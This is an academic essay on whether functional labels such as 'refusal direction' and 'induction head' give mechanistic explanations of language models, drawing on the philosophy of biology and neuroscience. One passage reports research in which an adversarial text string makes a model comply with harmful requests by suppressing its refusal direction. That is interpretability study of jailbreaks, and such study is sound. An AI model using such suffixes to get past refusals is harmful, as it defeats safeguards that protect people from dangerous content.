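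Neander thinks that physiologists need the historical notion of function. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that a part's normal or proper function can help explain how a body operates, even if that function is a selected one and so has no causal power of its own in the present. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that the main aim is to explain a system's current capacities, but suggests that a constraint from a part's history might solve some problems with functional explanations.

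Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that different fields use different notions of function seems the most sensible. Researchers need a part's history to explain why an organism has it, and its role to explain how the organism does something. How a trained model gets from a request to a refusal is a question of the second kind. A researcher who answers it by citing a feature is therefore claiming that the feature has a role function, and the right kind of evidence would show that the feature now contributes to producing the refusal.

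### Naming one item and defining a kind

A functional word can pick out a particular item or define a kind of thing. A surgeon who points at a patient's heart and says "the pump is failing" uses "pump" to pick out that organ, which has a location, a weight and a structure, and would still be there if the surgeon had used the wrong word. In "every circulatory system needs a pump", the word covers anything that does the job, whether it is made of muscle or of plastic and metal. Philosophers call a role *multiply realisable* when different sorts of thing can fill it.

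The two uses have different consequences if the label turns out to be wrong. Researchers who use "the refusal direction" as a name for one vector could discover that it represents harm instead and go on talking about the same vector. But if "refusal direction" means any direction with a certain effect, a vector without that effect was never a refusal direction, however researchers found it.

Sciences use functional words in both ways all the time. *Functions and Mechanisms* lists "vesicle", "neurotransmitter", "receptor", "channel" and "ocular dominance column" as terms in neuroscience that describe entities by their job rather than by size, shape or motion. The paper looks most closely at "neurotransmitter". Introductory textbooks usually give six criteria for calling a chemical a neurotransmitter:

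1. The ending of the sending cell contains the chemical.
2. The ending releases enough of it to affect the receiving cell, and the release depends on incoming calcium and on the voltage.
3. When an experimenter applies the chemical at a realistic concentration, it has exactly the effect of the naturally released transmitter.
4. The sending cell makes it.
5. Something removes it from the gap between the cells.
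6. Drugs known to imitate or block that transmitter imitate or block the effect.

The criteria for a neurotransmitter describe a role in the mechanism by which cells communicate, without mentioning evolution or specifying a molecular structure. They are rough, because some accepted neurotransmitters, including glutamate, do not meet one or more of them.

This is good evidence that a functional name doesn't disqualify a component. But neuroscientists could not apply the criteria if they knew only the chemical's role. For the third test, they have to put the chemical into a solution at a known concentration, so they need a way to identify it that doesn't depend on the signal it carries. A researcher who adds a refusal direction to a model's activations similarly needs an actual list of numbers to add.

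Functional kinds are useful because they let people ignore differences that don't matter for their purpose. Craver notes that describing a mechanism by its inputs and outputs helps biologists deal with variation between individuals, strains and species. But knowing that something belongs to a functional kind tells us little beyond its role. If something is a pump, we can infer that it moves fluid, but not that it has valves. An engineer who has repaired one pump can expect the next to work the same way only if the two have more in common than their function.

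### Induction heads

For this reason it matters whether "induction head" is a name for similar pieces of machinery or just for similar behaviour. An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model to continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. Given the six tokens

$$\text{Vera}_1\ \ \text{Lind}_2\ \ \text{met}_3\ \ \text{Tom}_4\ \ .{}_5\ \ \text{Vera}_6$$

it makes "Lind" more likely as the seventh. The rule is to find an earlier copy of the current token, look at what followed it, and predict that again.

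In the standard account, this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a *previous-token head*, copies information from each position to the next. The residual stream at position 2 then contains the information that the token there is "Lind" and that the token before it was "Vera".

The induction head acts in a later layer. At position 6, its weights turn the residual stream into a list of numbers called a query, $q_6$, which in effect asks for positions that come after "Vera". Its weights also compute a key $k_j$ for every position $j$ so far, and the key at position 2 matches, because of what the previous-token head put there. The head then divides its attention among the positions according to how well the keys match. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share that goes to position $j$ is

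$$a_{6j} = \frac{e^{q_6 \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{6} e^{q_6 \cdot k_i}}.$$

If the match is 4 at position 2 and 0 at the other five positions, position 2 gets $e^4/(e^4+5)$, or about 92 percent, of the attention. The head then copies information about the token at position 2 into the residual stream at position 6, in a form that raises the probability of "Lind".

Researchers usually find induction heads by testing what they do. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used repeated sequences of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends from a repeated token to the token that followed the earlier copy, and its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. The tokens are random so that a model can't predict them from its knowledge of English.

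The test measures where the head attends and what it writes, so it goes further than checking whether the whole model can copy. In Craver's terms, it gives something close to an isolated description. A head could pass and still contribute little when the model processes ordinary prose, so passing doesn't establish a role function in any other task.

The test also doesn't show how the head finds the right position. Suppose a different earlier head, acting at position 6, finds the first "Vera" and copies over its position, 1. A later head could then add one to that number and attend to position 2. It would attend to the same place and copy the same token as the standard head, but its query would contain a position instead of a token. Both designs would pass the test in a model that makes position information available in the residual stream.

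Heads that pass the test still have a good deal in common. As attention heads, they all compute queries and keys and move information in the same general way. To raise the probability of whatever token they attend to, they also need weights that turn information about a token into output that favors the same token. We can therefore infer some of the head's own structure from the label, but much less about the earlier parts it relies on.

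Later work fits this picture of partial similarity. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers on an artificial task and found that several induction heads formed and that their effects added up. These heads had many-to-many links with earlier previous-token heads, so even these small models did not have a separate two-head circuit for every induction head.

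In ordinary text, heads that behave differently can also produce similar copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-level heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Both kinds of head help a model repeat a passage, but only the token-level heads are vital for repeating nonsense.

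A head can also lose the role. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads in 12 language models with "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt are demonstrating. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. An engineer could refer to each of them by the same layer and number throughout that change. If a head were nothing more than its function, it could not have remained the same head when its function changed.

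Induction heads therefore easily meet the first half of 2′, and individual heads can meet the second half when someone traces how their weights produce the match and the copy. When another head passes the test and gets the same label, researchers can make a good guess about how it works, but they still have to check that guess.

### When a functional label adds information

The powder's "hallucinogenic virtue" resembles an answer in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it contains a sleep-inducing power. The worry is that citing the refusal feature explains no more than that answer does.

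The candidate's answer is a weak explanation because it had to be true if opium puts people to sleep at all. By contrast, the claim that one substance in opium causes most of the effect could have been false, because the effect might have required a mixture. In the early nineteenth century, the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated such a substance and named it after Morpheus, the god of dreams. The name "morphine" is almost as functional as "sleep-inducing power", but it refers to a chemical that people can weigh, and whose structure later helped explain how it acts on nerve cells.

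A claim that uses a functional label adds information about a capacity only if the claim could be false of a system that has the capacity. "Whatever makes the model refuse was active" adds nothing, because it is true of every refusal. "The activity along this particular vector was high, and lowering it would have prevented the refusal" does add information, because a model could refuse by a route that doesn't involve the vector, or through many directions, none of which matters much by itself.

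A label that passes this test is informative, but it helps explain *how* the system does something only if the role it names differs from the capacity being explained. This is why Cummins required the analysing capacities to be simpler and different in type. If $\psi$-ing is refusing and the feature's job is "making the model refuse", we have found a place where we can control the behaviour, but we have not divided the behaviour into anything simpler. If the job is "carrying to later layers the information that the request is harmful", we have divided refusing into separate steps, and can then ask what the later layers do with that information.

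A label that explains almost nothing in one case can therefore be useful in another. Arditi and colleagues also studied a string of odd text that makes one of the models comply with a harmful request when added to it, and they found that the string suppresses the refusal direction. The label "refusal direction" helps explain why the string works, because the string could have worked in another way, such as by preventing the model from detecting the topic.

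### Whether functions depend on the investigator

The second objection is that what counts as a function depends partly on the observer. The heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, and doctors find the noise useful. Ruth Millikan objected that Cummins's account can't explain why pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is a side effect. Paul Griffiths raised a similar problem using the example of a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt helps the pipe control the flow, yet it seems odd to say that the dirt has a function.

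Cummins accepted much of this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that no objective line separates genuine functions from other effects. The heart is a pump relative to circulation and a noise maker relative to the capacity to produce sounds. He could dismiss the dirt as uninteresting, because blocking a liquid is neither simpler than controlling its flow nor very different from it. The encyclopedia notes that critics find this restriction vague. Paul Davies proposed a stricter one, which counts an effect as a function only if it contributes to the capacity of a hierarchically organised system. Shaking the breastbone is then not a function of the heartbeat, because it contributes nothing to circulation or to any related capacity of the organism.

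In *Functions and Mechanisms*, Craver says that an observer's interests determine where a hierarchy of mechanisms ends. Scientists who study spatial memory care about NMDA receptors because the receptors help strengthen connections between nerve cells. Other scientists study the same receptors for their suspected role in chronic pain or programmed cell death. How scientists divide a system into parts can also depend on which behaviour they want to explain.

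This is not damaging on Craver's view, because an investigator's interests can't make a claim about a function true. A role function is a relation between an item, its activity, a system and a capacity of that system. The question "What is the function of this receptor?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the system and the capacity, just as "How far away is Paris?" is incomplete until someone says from where. Once an investigator has chosen the capacity, it is a matter of fact whether the system has it, whether the proposed part exists and whether the part makes a difference to it. For example, a scientist who wants to find a role for NMDA receptors in digestion can still be wrong that they have one.

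Researchers studying "refusal" in chat models need to specify which behaviour they mean. One may want to explain why a model declines dangerous requests, and another why it fails to comply for any reason, including that the request is too vague to answer. They could disagree about whether a certain direction is a component and both be right, because they are explaining different behaviours. A separate problem is that, even for a single behaviour, more than one way of dividing the model into parts might fit the evidence.

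People's interests affect what they call a malfunction, as well as which question they ask. Suppose a direction makes a model refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room. Experiments can show that the direction has this effect, but not that the model ought to have answered. Craver argues that we can't infer how an item ought to behave from a description of what causes what, even if we add a history of selection. Anyone who calls the refusal a malfunction needs a standard, such as what the developer intended or what users need, and has to defend it separately.

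## Whether a functional explanation is already a mechanistic one

Premise 1 implies that "something detects harm, and something else then triggers a refusal" isn't yet a mechanistic explanation, because it names no parts. Philosophers have argued over a similar requirement in psychology, where researchers often explain memory or perception without mentioning nerve cells.

### The mechanism sketch argument

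Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that functional analyses are already mechanistic explanations, although incomplete ones. A functional analysis explains a capacity by splitting it into simpler capacities without identifying what has them. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* describes two relevant forms. A *task analysis* might divide the capacity to follow a recipe into reading, recognising the ingredients and so on, all of which are capacities of the cook. A *boxology*, usually a diagram with boxes and arrows, divides the system itself into components that psychologists know only by their functions, such as a store of previously seen faces.

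A mechanism sketch is an incomplete description of a mechanism, with black boxes or vague verbs such as "process" where the author doesn't know the details. The argument runs as follows:

- (a) Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
- (b) A functional analysis describes what goes on in a mechanism but leaves out at least some of the structures that do it.
- (c) A description of a mechanism with such gaps is a mechanism sketch.
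- (d) A mechanism sketch is a mechanistic explanation, although an incomplete one.
- (e) So psychological explanations are mechanistic.

Most of the dispute is about (b), which assumes that a functional analysis describes a mechanism. Piccinini and Craver defend this assumption on the grounds that a capacity can be divided on paper in many ways. They say that a proposed sub-capacity helps to explain the whole only if specific components or configurations of components have it, and that the division is otherwise arbitrary.

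Piccinini and Craver also think that facts about functions and facts about structures limit each other. De Vivo (2016), in *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation*, quotes their definition of a "direct constraint", which holds when the functions in an analysis restrict which structures could perform them, or the structures restrict which functions they could have. For example, a memory store that keeps information for years can't consist of a chemical that breaks down within minutes, unless something keeps replacing the chemical. Piccinini and Craver conclude that psychology isn't explanatorily autonomous from neuroscience. De Vivo replies that psychology could be autonomous even if its explanations are mechanistic, because it answers different questions.

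*The Distinctness Question* is sympathetic to Piccinini and Craver's conclusion but not to their argument. It would limit the claim to boxologies, because a task analysis assigns capacities to the whole system, whereas a mechanistic explanation assigns them to its parts. Many boxologies contain no neural terms, so a sketch can't simply be a text with some neural terms and some gaps. The paper concludes that whether an explanation is a sketch must depend on whether the person offering it intends to refer to neural structures. But Piccinini and Craver argue about what functional analyses should be, so their argument can't show what psychologists actually intend. It would be better evidence if psychologists had replaced functional terms with terms for neural structures over time.

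To decide whether a diagram is a mechanism sketch, it seems more useful to ask what would make it wrong than what its author intended. If the diagram would be wrong unless some parts of the system did what the boxes describe, it makes a claim about a mechanism, whatever the author had in mind. If intentions decided the question, two researchers could draw the same diagram and only one of them would have drawn a mechanism sketch, which is awkward for anyone who wants to evaluate the diagram.

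### What a model has to map onto

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) turns this idea into a requirement for models, the *model-to-mechanism-mapping* constraint, or 3M. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in it. A model that fails this constraint may still describe and predict the phenomenon, but it doesn't explain it.

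One of their examples is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements. People who wag their two index fingers in opposite phase, and gradually speed up, find that the fingers switch to moving in phase. Let $\phi$ be the phase difference between the fingers. The model is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi,$$

where $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. Opposite phase, $\phi = \pi$, is stable only while $b/a$ is above $\tfrac14$, so the equation correctly gives a sudden switch. But $a$ and $b$ don't stand for anything in the nervous system, and $\phi$ is a relation between the moving fingers, which is the behaviour that needs explaining.

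3M allows an explanatory model to idealise and leave out a great deal, and Kaplan and Craver ask only for a *plausible* mapping. A variable can correspond to an activity or a feature of the organisation, so it doesn't need to match a separate piece of tissue. Piccinini and Craver likewise allow a component to be so spread out that nobody could describe its structure neatly. By this standard, a variable for "how harmful the request is" could correspond to the size of a neural network's activations along some direction, provided that the direction has the causal role the variable represents.

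Some critics think that 3M still excludes good explanations. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, discusses a model that explains why neurons with different molecular make-up respond to input in similar ways. Mapping the model onto the channels of one neuron wouldn't explain this similarity, because the other neurons have different channels. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) raises a related difficulty for 3M from computational neuroscience. These objections work best against a version of 3M that requires a mapping onto molecules. The neurons in Ross's case might still share a coarser organisation that the model could map onto.

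### Explaining without matching physical parts

Weiskopf's *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* gives the fullest case against (b). Weiskopf agrees that many psychological models have components and describe causes. But some of these components don't correspond to any distinct part of the brain, and Weiskopf thinks the models can explain behaviour anyway.

One of Weiskopf's examples is JIM, a model of how people recognise objects. Its seven layers start with the edges in an image, combine them into simple solids such as blocks and cones, and end with a guess at what the object is. The model groups features of the same solid by making the cells that represent them fire in step. It does this with "fast enabling links", which carry signals between cells at effectively infinite speed. JIM's designers acknowledge that real cells don't have such links, but they expected to need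 them in later versions too. Weiskopf calls this use of a component known to be false *fictionalisation*.

Modellers also use *reification*, which means treating something as a single object when no such object exists. For example, a model of sentence comprehension contains a limited quantity called "activation", which corresponds in the brain to a mixture of neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and connectivity. In *functional abstraction*, modellers group things by what they do, even if the groups cut across anatomical boundaries. A model of how people sort objects into categories has "attentional gates" that make some properties of an object count for more. Attention must affect the sorting somehow, but the gates need not have a specific location in the brain.

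Weiskopf argues that such models meet the usual standards for an explanation. Like people, JIM performs about equally well when an image is reversed or rescaled, but worse when it is rotated. Researchers can also use these models to answer questions about what would happen in other circumstances, by changing a model's settings or damaging a component.

This is a good reason to think that "sketch" covers two different faults. A black box is an omission that further research can fill in, whereas a link with infinite speed is a falsehood that added detail can't correct. But it's doubtful that the falsehood explains anything. Weiskopf says that something in the brain must do what the links do, and JIM would explain less if nothing there made the relevant cells fire in step.

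In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf distinguishes two ways to improve an explanation. Psychologists can add detail at the same level, for example by saying how a memory store encodes words and how quickly they fade. They can also go down a level and say which cells make up the store. If a psychological model has no gaps at its own level, Weiskopf sees no reason to call it a sketch. This seems right, because otherwise an account of muscle contraction that names the proteins but not their atoms would also be a sketch.

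Weiskopf's other reason for denying that these models are mechanistic is that they don't represent spatial layout. The distance between the two cells matters in a diagram of a synapse, but the lengths of the arrows mean nothing in Alan Baddeley's diagram of working memory, which has separate boxes for sounds and images. Economists can similarly explain what a central bank does to the money markets without saying where those markets are.

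Gualtiero Piccinini replied in the comments under Weiskopf's blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* that mechanistic models leave out many things, sometimes including spatial relations, and that omitting these just makes a model sketchier. Weiskopf answered that if a part can be smeared out and irregular, we learn very little about a system by calling it a mechanism. Another commenter wondered whether the dispute was partly about words, since both sides want a component to be robust, meaning detectable in several independent ways.

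The dispute about space is hard to apply to neural networks. The third attention head of the tenth layer has a set position in the network's design, but its physical location on a chip makes no difference to what it computes. If parts needed a definite place in physical space, neither attention heads nor directions would qualify. A fairer requirement is a place in the network's computation, such as a layer and a set of units. A direction meets this requirement even though it involves all the numbers in the residual stream.

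### When leaving out the parts does no harm

Critics including David Barrett and Lawrence Shapiro think functional analysis is a different kind of explanation because it leaves out structure. Behaviour alone can support such an analysis. Someone might multiply 48 by 6 by adding 48 repeatedly, or by adding $6 \times 40$ to $6 \times 8$. Changing the 6 to a 9 requires three more additions with the first method but no more steps with the second. A psychologist could therefore get evidence about which method a person uses by timing the answers, without looking at the brain.

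*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) examines a case of this kind that Shapiro uses. In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of numbers, then a test number, and asked whether the test number had been on the list. With a list of four numbers, people who stopped at the first match would need an average of $(1+2+3+4)/4 = 2.5$ comparisons when the test number was there and 4 when it wasn't, so "yes" should be faster than "no". Sternberg found that the times were equal, and concluded that people check the whole list either way.

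The conclusion explains why people take as long to say "yes" as to say "no", and it's hard to see what naming brain regions would add. Rumana accepts this but points out that the question is *contrastive*: it is about why one thing happened rather than another, so a single difference can answer it. Rumana also concedes that general explanations of a type of behaviour may leave out structure, since different structures could produce it. The sketch argument still applies, but only to the full explanation of an individual piece of behaviour, where everything that made a difference to the event is relevant, including the objects involved.

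"Why did the model refuse this request but answer that one?" is a contrastive question, and "harm detection was active for only one of them" may be enough to answer it. But that answer is not enough to explain how the model gets from a request to a refusal.

Rumana resists even the narrower argument in a different way. Sternberg's instructions, not anything in the participants' brains, determined which lever was correct. If a functional analysis explains how people respond *correctly*, it has to relate what goes on in them to a task that exists independently of them. That would make it more than a description of a mechanism. People who think a task is just whatever a mechanism does, or was selected to do, can reject this. Rumana doesn't try to prove them wrong and argues only that the sketch argument depends on whether they are right.

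### Abstract explanations that are still mechanistic

Others deny that a mechanistic explanation has to approach full detail. In *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that even ideally complete mechanistic explanations omit some details. In their view, if many systems share a phenomenon, the explanation should cite what those systems have in common, and the details of one system would obscure this.

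Arnon Levy and William Bechtel make a similar case in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), with an example from gene regulation. In one common arrangement, gene X turns on gene Y, and gene Z turns on only when the products of both X and Y are present. Suppose the product of Y takes five minutes to build up. A two-minute signal to X then has no effect on Z, while a ten-minute signal turns Z on after a delay. The arrangement filters out brief signals, and this explanation works for any genes connected this way.

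The explanation leaves out the chemistry of the genes but includes three parts and the connections between them. It would be false of a cell that ignored brief signals for some other reason, such as a slow receptor on its surface. So even a very abstract explanation can make a claim about parts. Boone, Piccinini, Levy and Bechtel would regard the missing chemistry as irrelevant to whether the explanation is mechanistic, whereas according to the 2011 argument, missing structure is a gap.

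### A network that adds on a clock face

These positions are easier to compare on a small network whose inner workings researchers have studied in detail. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime, and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, the answer for $3 + 6$ is 2. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of $p$, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

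The capacity is to give the right remainder for every pair. Describing this capacity doesn't explain how the network does it, since a table with all $p^2$ answers would have the same capacity.

**The algorithm** gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$s_k(c) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $k$ is a whole number from 1 to $p-1$, called a frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of $p$. Since $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $k$, this happens only when $c$ is the right remainder. For $3+6$ with $p=7$ and $k=1$, the scores are:

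| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

When $p$ is large, a single frequency scores the right answer only slightly above the best wrong one. With $p = 113$, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer about 0.998. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens the gap because the best wrong answer differs between frequencies. With $p = 7$, the scores for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ add up to 2 for the right answer and at most 0.40 for any other.

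The network can't compute this score directly from $a+b$, because it doesn't yet have the sum. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, it can use the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb,$$

and then obtain the score as $\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$.

The weights have to carry out these steps. In a simplified version with $k = 1$, the input weights turn 3 into the pair $(\cos 3w, \sin 3w) = (-0.90, 0.43)$ and 6 into $(0.62, -0.78)$. The middle of the network multiplies and combines these numbers into $(-0.22, 0.97)$, the pair for both 9 and 2. The output weights for each $c$ hold the pair $(\cos wc, \sin wc)$, so $c = 2$ gets the highest score. In a real network, each of these quantities is spread over many units, and the multiplication is only approximate.

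Neel Nanda and colleagues reported this algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with $p = 113$ on 30 percent of all pairs. It first memorised those pairs and only much later became accurate on the rest, a delay called "grokking". The researchers found that the input weights consisted mostly of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and that the network relied on five of them. Removing these five from the output ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm.

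This looked like the way such networks add, but Ziqian Zhong and colleagues soon found another. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), they called the procedure above the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza, in a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. The Pizza averages the pairs for $a$ and $b$, which gives a point inside a circle. This point lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on $a+b$, and later units work out the answer from that line. The resulting score is roughly

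$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Both procedures score the right answer highest, but the extra factor makes the Pizza's margin over the next-highest answer depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$. With $p=7$ and $k=1$, the Clock's margin is 0.38 for both $3+6$ and $4+5$, while the Pizza's is 0.08 for $3+6$ and 0.34 for $4+5$. Zhong and colleagues also found networks with more complicated procedures, and some that ran several in parallel.

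Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks which had seemed to use different algorithms share a more abstract one. Roughly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the frequencies together leave only one. In the example with $p=7$, where the correct answer is 2, the wrong answers with the highest scores are 1 and 3 for $k=1$, and 5 and 6 for $k=2$, so only 2 scores high for both frequencies. The Clock and the Pizza can compute the scores for each frequency differently but still combine the frequencies in the same way.

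Neither the capacity alone nor a score formula that only fits the outputs is a mechanistic explanation. The formula would perfectly fit a network that stored every score in a table, just as the finger equation fits the switch without describing the nervous system. Under 3M, the explanation begins to be mechanistic when the steps *before* the score, such as $\cos wa$ and $\cos w(a+b)$, correspond to things in the network.

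Piccinini and Craver's 2011 argument implies that the algorithm is a mechanism sketch once someone offers it as an account of what the network does inside. Describing the weights that carry out each step completes the sketch. On Weiskopf's view, the algorithm could already be a full explanation if experiments supported its steps. It would be mechanistic only if the steps also matched distinct parts, and Weiskopf might not count quantities spread over many units as distinct parts. On Levy and Bechtel's view, the algorithm can be both mechanistic and complete if the question is what many networks with different weights have in common. All of these philosophers could accept the weight-level account as mechanistic, although it may be too detailed to answer that question.

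Rumana's point about tasks applies here too. The weights explain why the network answered 2, but not why 2 is correct. For that we also need the arithmetic, which would be the same if no one had trained the network.

### What philosophers claim for interpretability

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook apply the mechanistic view to AI in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They complain that much research on explainable AI proceeds piece by piece and doesn't show how a trained system works as a whole, and they recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to find the *functional organisation* of complex systems. Weiskopf could accept this goal and still deny that a functional organisation is a mechanism. Using these methods doesn't settle the question, because they might fail to find a part for every function.

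Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) includes neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns among a network's possible components. An engineer can list the layers in advance, but researchers have to infer circuits and patterns from experiments. Rabiza proposes dividing the network's behaviour into functions, locating the components responsible, and putting them back together to see whether they account for the behaviour. This strategy allows researchers to know a component first by its role. But an inferred component is a hypothesis, as Watson's holes in RNA were, and listing activation patterns as a type of component doesn't show that any particular pattern is one.

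Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard in the paper mentioned earlier. They define mechanistic interpretability partly by its aim of giving causal-mechanistic explanations, which trace how a network gets from its input to its output step by step. They also want explanations to be *faithful*, which means that the intermediate steps, as well as the final answer, should match what happens in the network. The score formula by itself fails this test. The Clock passes if the network's activations contain the quantities that the Clock requires at the right stages, and a researcher could discover that they don't. (Formal work on causal abstraction makes this kind of matching precise.)

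### Premise 1 again

As it stands, premise 1 rules out every mechanism sketch, since a sketch can leave some of its parts unnamed. Biologists would then not have had even an incomplete mechanistic explanation of protein synthesis while they were looking for the molecule that puts amino acids in order. That is too strict. But if any division of a capacity were enough, the score formula would count as mechanistic even for a network that looked up its answers in a table. A better version is:

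1′. A mechanistic explanation must attribute the operations it describes to parts of the system, and it is complete only if it identifies those parts in enough detail to answer the question.

Under 1′, "something detects harm, and something else triggers a refusal" is a mechanism sketch if the speaker means that two parts of the model do these things. The sketch is incomplete because it doesn't identify the parts, and it is false if no parts do these things. A researcher who then says that a certain direction detects harm proposes one of the missing parts. If that direction isn't a working part, the proposal is a mistaken mechanistic explanation, but the sketch might still be true because some other part detects harm.

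Weiskopf could keep the stricter premise and accept that explanations in terms of features are often not mechanistic, but deny that this makes them bad explanations. The name "mechanistic interpretability" would then not fit those explanations, even if they are good ones. Researchers would still have to check that a feature plays the causal role its label describes, because Weiskopf requires evidence for functional components as well.

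## What features and circuits are, and where their functional labels come from

According to Premise 3, researchers identify features and circuits only by the contribution that an explanation cites them for. The refusal direction was a partial exception, because the candidates for it came from the model's inputs rather than its refusals. To check other cases, we need to separate two steps. Researchers *locate* an item by specifying which numbers in the network they mean, and they *label* it by describing what it does or stands for.

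### Neurons and probes

A neuron is one entry in a layer's list of numbers. The network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, which gives the entries a special status that other directions lack, and researchers call this a *privileged basis*. Anyone can pick out a neuron by its layer and number without knowing what it does. Researchers label its function later, usually from the inputs that give it high values. Barez and colleagues describe early studies in which researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or brackets.

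Many neurons don't fit any single functional label. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. A popular explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. The properties interfere slightly, which does little harm if few of them occur at once. If this is how networks work, neurons are real items with clear boundaries but often poor candidates for parts of a mechanism, like the four slabs of Craver's dog.

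A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. They might record the activations for a thousand film reviews, half of them positive, and fit a direction along which the positive reviews score higher. Here researchers have the label before they find the direction, because it comes with the data. But the label describes the reviews, and researchers fit the direction without using the network's output.

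Researchers can also probe for the model's own behaviour. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example. A probe that accurately predicts refusals from one layer shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because earlier layers might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

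### How a sparse autoencoder finds its directions

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels at all. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record its activations at one point in the network, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each activation $x$ as

$$x \approx \hat x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, which is usually much larger than the number of entries in $x$. Each latent $i$ has a direction $d_i$, a list of numbers as long as $x$. The number $f_i(x)$ is how active the latent is on this activation, and it is zero for most latents most of the time. The list $b$ is the same for every input and serves as a starting point. In a simple version, the autoencoder computes

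$$f_i(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i \cdot (x-b) + c_i\bigr),$$

where the weights $w_i$ determine what the latent responds to and the number $c_i$ shifts its threshold.

Training adjusts $b$, $d_i$, $w_i$ and $c_i$ to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the $f_i$ and is weighted by $\lambda$. Each $d_i$ has length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$.

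Suppose activations have two entries, there are three latents, $b = (1, 0)$, and $\lambda = 0.4$. If the activation is $x = (4, 4)$, then $x - b = (3, 4)$.

| Latent | $w_i$ | $c_i$ | $d_i$ | $f_i(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | max(0, −1) = 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | max(0, −2) = 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −2.2 | (0.6, 0.8) | max(0, 4.8) = 4.8 |

The rewritten activation is $(1,0) + 4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.88, 3.84)$. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is $0.4 \times 4.8 = 1.92$, for a total of 1.96. Latents 1 and 2 could rebuild the activation perfectly with activities of 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 2.80. Because of the penalty, the description with one active latent has the lower total, despite its small error.

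Neither term involves the model's output or any human concept. Researchers choose which layer to study and hope that rarely active directions will be meaningful, but the search doesn't take a latent's function into account. Premise 3 is therefore false of SAE latents. The difficulty is instead that a direction can be useful for rewriting activations even if the later layers don't use it.

### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

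An SAE may have millions of latents, so a second language model usually labels them. It reads passages on which a latent is active, writes a description, and then uses that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such labels depend only on what activates the latent, not on how it affects the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues note that random structure can also score highly, so even a good score can mislead.

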